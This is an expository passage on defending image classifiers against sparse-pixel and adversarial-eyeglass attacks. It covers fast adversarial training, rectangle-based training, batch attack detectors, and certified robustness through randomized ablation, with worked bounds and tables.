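Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the middle term of the bound above and reduces the last from $4C$ to $3C$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the error even smoother but gives less weight to the attacked images, which can make the network less robust.

TRADES already includes a form of both ideas. Zhong and colleagues added the averaged soft labels and also put random noise on the training images, which may help because it changes more pixels than the one-step attack does. They tested combinations of these methods with sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels:

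| One-step training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% |
| sAT with the mixed error | 2.6% |
| sAT with averaged soft labels | 29.3% |
| sAT with averaged soft labels and noise | 43.8% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% |
| sTRADES with averaged soft labels and noise | 63.0% |

Soft labels mattered most, since the mixed error alone did not prevent the collapse. The best combination, called Fast-LS-$\ell_0$, took 50 minutes to train. The original 20-step sTRADES took five and a half hours and reached 61.7% accuracy under attack. But the fast network classified only 82.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.8% for the slow one. The single step probably did not cause this drop, because adding the same soft labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES gave 82.2% on unaltered images and 65.5% under attack. On ImageNet-100, the fast method cut training time to about 44 hours.

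### Training on rectangles to resist eyeglasses

Sparse training at 120 pixels provides little evidence about defending against eyeglass frames, which cover thousands of pixels. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik first tested whether standard defences against dense attacks would stop the frames. They used the 2016 dodging attack on digital photographs only.

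Adversarial training against dense attacks did poorly. The researchers let the attacks change every pixel by up to 4 or 8 steps on the 256-level scale, but training made no progress when they allowed 16. The most robust networks, trained with the 8-step limit, correctly classified fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs, about 20 percentage points below the original network, and fewer than 40% when the eyeglass attack was strong. Raising the limit in stages, up to 32 steps, preserved more accuracy on unaltered photographs but left the networks far less robust.

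Randomized smoothing did even worse. This defence adds random noise to every pixel of many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak eyeglass attacks and often fell to nearly zero under strong ones. But under the stronger versions of a second attack, which put stickers on stop signs, smoothing kept slightly more than 60% accuracy, while the best adversarially trained network kept less than 50%.

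Wu and colleagues think these failures occurred because the training had prepared the networks for the wrong attack, not because it hadn't worked. The same networks were much more robust to the dense attacks they had been trained on. Dense training includes only small changes, whereas the later test by Sharif and colleagues with capped colours suggested that the frames rely on large ones.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks on images partly covered by an adversarial rectangle. The rectangle has a fixed size, but the attack can put it anywhere in the image and fill it with any colours. Finding the worst rectangle exactly would take too long. A 60×60 square, which covers slightly more pixels than the eyeglass frames, fits into a 224×224 image in 27,225 positions, and each position would need its own search for colours. The researchers developed two faster ways to find harmful rectangles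 and used them in adversarial training.

They report that the resulting networks were highly robust to all the physical attacks they studied, including the eyeglass frames, although the training had used only rectangles. In their view, these attacks all cover part of the object, and an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep the covering small. The tests were digital, so they don't show what happens when someone wears printed frames in front of a camera, although printing usually weakens the attack. Tests of this kind also can't rule out that a better pattern or a larger pair of glasses would defeat the defence.

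### Detecting attacks

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise altered images. Sharif and colleagues tested one in their 2019 eyeglass study. They attached a small network to the middle of the VGG face-recognition network and trained the small network on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, along with an adversarial version of each. When they tested it on images of 20 other people, it caught every adversarial image and raised no false alarms.

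The researchers then trained the generator that produces the eyeglass patterns to fool the detector as well as the face-recognition network. In digital tests, dodging always succeeded. Impersonation always succeeded against the network trained to recognise ten people. Against the one trained to recognise 143, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 88% without a detector. The new patterns were slightly less convincing, with people judging 43% of them to be real designs, compared with 49% of the digital patterns made without a detector.

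A newer detector, by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, examines a batch of images instead of judging them one by one. It compares the batch with a reference set of unaltered images and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The comparison uses the features that the classifier computes just before its final scores, and it looks at two properties:

- how widely the features of different images are spread;
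- how much the features of each image vary when the detector adds slight random noise to it.

Attacks tend to push images away from the region where natural images lie, and the altered images often end up close to a decision boundary, where small changes have larger effects.

To set its alarm threshold, the detector pools the two sets, splits the pool at random 100 times and measures the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the difference between the original two sets is larger than about 95% of these random ones. At most 5% of unaltered batches should then cause a false alarm. The detector's power is the share of attacked batches that cause an alarm.

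The power against Sparse-PGD was 1.000 at every budget tested, from 10 to 100 pixels. Each batch consisted of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

#### Attackers who know about the detector

The 2019 detector also had a perfect score until the attacker took it into account. Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who knew how their detector worked, but only with dense attacks. These attackers tried to fool the classifier while keeping the batch as similar as possible to the reference set. Their detector's power fell from 1.000 to 0.818 for batches of ten images, but was 0.998 for 20 images and 1.000 for 30 or more.

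Using two measures helped. When the detector relied only on the spread of the features, its power against informed attackers was 0.186 for 10 images and 0.614 for 50. Attackers appear to find it harder to hide the effect of random noise while still fooling the classifier.

This is better evidence than there was for the 2019 detector, but it does not settle whether sparse attacks can be detected. An attacker who can change a few pixels by large amounts may be able to avoid detection in ways that a dense attacker cannot. The iterative attacks in the study also ran for only five steps, whereas each attack in the pixel benchmark ran for 10,000. A longer search might find batches that look more ordinary.

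#### What a batch test can catch

The detector also needs a fairly large share of the batch to be adversarial. Against an ordinary dense attack, with batches of 50 images, its power was 0.900 when 40% of the images were adversarial and 0.350 when 20% were. Larger batches can partly make up for a smaller share. In another test, with a stronger dense attack and 10% adversarial images, the power rose from 0.650 for 50 images to 0.961 for 1,000. The researchers estimate that halving the adversarial share requires about four times as many images, counting both the batch and the reference set.

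Such a test suits a service that monitors a stream of images for attacks, but is less suitable for a door that has to accept or reject one person. An alarm doesn't show which images are adversarial, and harmless changes in the kind of images received can also trigger it. For example, fifty video frames of one person would differ from a reference set of many faces even if the person wore no glasses.

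The researchers avoided this problem in a small test on video by comparing attacked clips with unaltered clips of the same activity. Their method detected 81.5% of 65 videos altered by a sparse attack, with no false alarms. A guard at a door would need a trusted recording of the same person to make a similar comparison.

### Proving that a few pixels cannot change the answer

New attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that withstood earlier ones. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer on a given image. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) presents a simple way to obtain certificates when the budget limits how many pixels can change. The classifier makes many copies of the image, keeps only a few randomly chosen pixels in each, classifies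 every copy and returns the most common answer.

The removed pixels need a marker that the network cannot confuse with a colour. In a greyscale image, Levine and Feizi represent a pixel of brightness $s$ by the two numbers $s$ and $1 - s$, which always add up to 1, and a removed pixel by two zeros. They train the network on images with the same number of pixels removed as in the images used for the later vote.

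#### Deriving the bound

Suppose an image has $d$ pixels, each copy keeps $j$ of them, and an attacker alters $k$. If a copy contains none of the altered pixels, it is exactly the same before and after the attack, so the network must give it the same label. The probability of this is

$$q = \frac{\binom{d-k}{j}}{\binom{d}{j}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{d-j-i}{d-i}$$

The fraction of binomials is the number of ways to keep $j$ unaltered pixels divided by the number of ways to keep any $j$ pixels. The product gives the same probability by placing the altered pixels one at a time among the pixels that the copy removes.

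Let $p$ be the share of all possible copies that vote for the winning class before the attack. The attack can affect only a share $1 - q$ of the copies. Even if all of those had voted for the winner and now vote for something else, the winner keeps at least $p - (1 - q)$. A class with more than half of the votes wins however the rest are divided, so the answer cannot change if

$$p > 0.5 + (1 - q)$$

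For an MNIST digit, $d$ is 784. If each copy keeps 45 pixels and the attacker alters eight, then

$$q = \frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \cdots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62$$

At most 38% of the votes can change, so the certificate requires the winning class to have more than about 88% of them. The requirement rises quickly with the number of altered pixels:

| Altered pixels | Chance that a copy misses them all | Votes the winner needs |
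|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 55.7% |
| 4 | 0.789 | 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.622 | 87.8% |
| 11 | 0.520 | 98.0% |
| 12 | 0.489 | no certificate possible |

The argument makes no assumption about the network or the attack. The attacker may know every parameter and choose any pixels and colours.

There are far too many possible copies to classify them all, because each keeps a different set of 45 of the 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi instead classify a random sample and calculate a lower limit for the true share of votes. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for "7", the true share is at least about 88.3% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to certify the result against changes to eight pixels. If 90 of 100 copies do, the share is the same but the sample is too small to certify eight pixels. Because the certificate relies on a sample, it has a small chance of being wrong, which a larger sample can reduce.

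#### What the certificates cover

Keeping fewer pixels makes it less likely that a copy contains an altered one, but also makes the copies harder to classify. If each copy keeps five pixels, the formula could in principle certify an MNIST image against 101 changed pixels, but Levine and Feizi's classifier then gets only about 32% of the digits right. With 45 pixels it gets about 97% right, and the median certificate covers eight changed pixels, or about 1% of the image.

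On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels, about 0.03% of a 224×224 image. Another method, published at about the same time, replaced pixels with random values instead of removing them. Its median certificate covered one pixel on ImageNet and four on MNIST.

Levine and Feizi's attacks on their own MNIST classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence. The true median therefore lies between the eight pixels they could certify and the 31 their attacks needed.

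#### Tighter bounds

The condition above counts all the other classes as one. If their votes are split, the winning class can be safe with fewer votes. An attack on eight pixels can move at most 38% of all votes from the winner to another class, so a lead of more than 76 percentage points is enough. A class with 82% of the votes is safe if no other class has more than 5%, even though it falls short of 88%. However, the sample must then give reliable limits on every class's share of the votes at once, which is harder when there are many classes.

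Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) went further in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. A bound is tight if no method could certify more pixels from the vote shares alone. Their bound also covers a weaker guarantee, that the correct class stays among the few classes with the most votes.

This guarantee is easier to meet because an attacker has to raise three other classes above a class to push it out of the top three. That is impossible if the class still has more than a quarter of the votes after the attack, since four classes cannot all have more than a quarter. In the MNIST example, a class needs about 63% of the original votes to be guaranteed a place in the top three, instead of 88%.

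#### Connected patches

Random ablation can certify very small patches but works poorly for larger ones. The chance that a copy contains no altered pixels must be more than one half. For a 20×20 patch on a 224×224 image, each copy can therefore keep at most 86 pixels. For eyeglass frames that cover 3,260 pixels, the limit is ten, and no network could recognise a face from ten scattered pixels.

Using the fact that the altered pixels are next to each other can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose each copy keeps one vertical band of the image, 25 pixels wide, and removes everything else. If bands may wrap around the edge, there are 224 of them, and a patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most 20 + 25 − 1 = 44. Each of those 44 votes could move from the winner to its closest rival, so a lead of more than 88 votes guarantees that the patch cannot change the answer. Each band contains 5,600 pixels,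 which give the network far more information than 86 scattered ones. There are also few enough bands to classify them all, so the certificate holds with certainty. The same two researchers later based a defence on this idea.

Vertical bands would not help much against eyeglasses, because the frames stretch across most of the face. Horizontal bands would work better. If the frames fit into a strip 60 pixels tall and each band is 20 pixels tall, the frames touch at most 79 of the 224 bands. The winning identity then needs a lead of more than 158 votes, which means at least 192 of the 224 votes if there is only one rival. In that case, the network would have to recognise the person in about 86% of the bands, including many that show only hair, chin or background.
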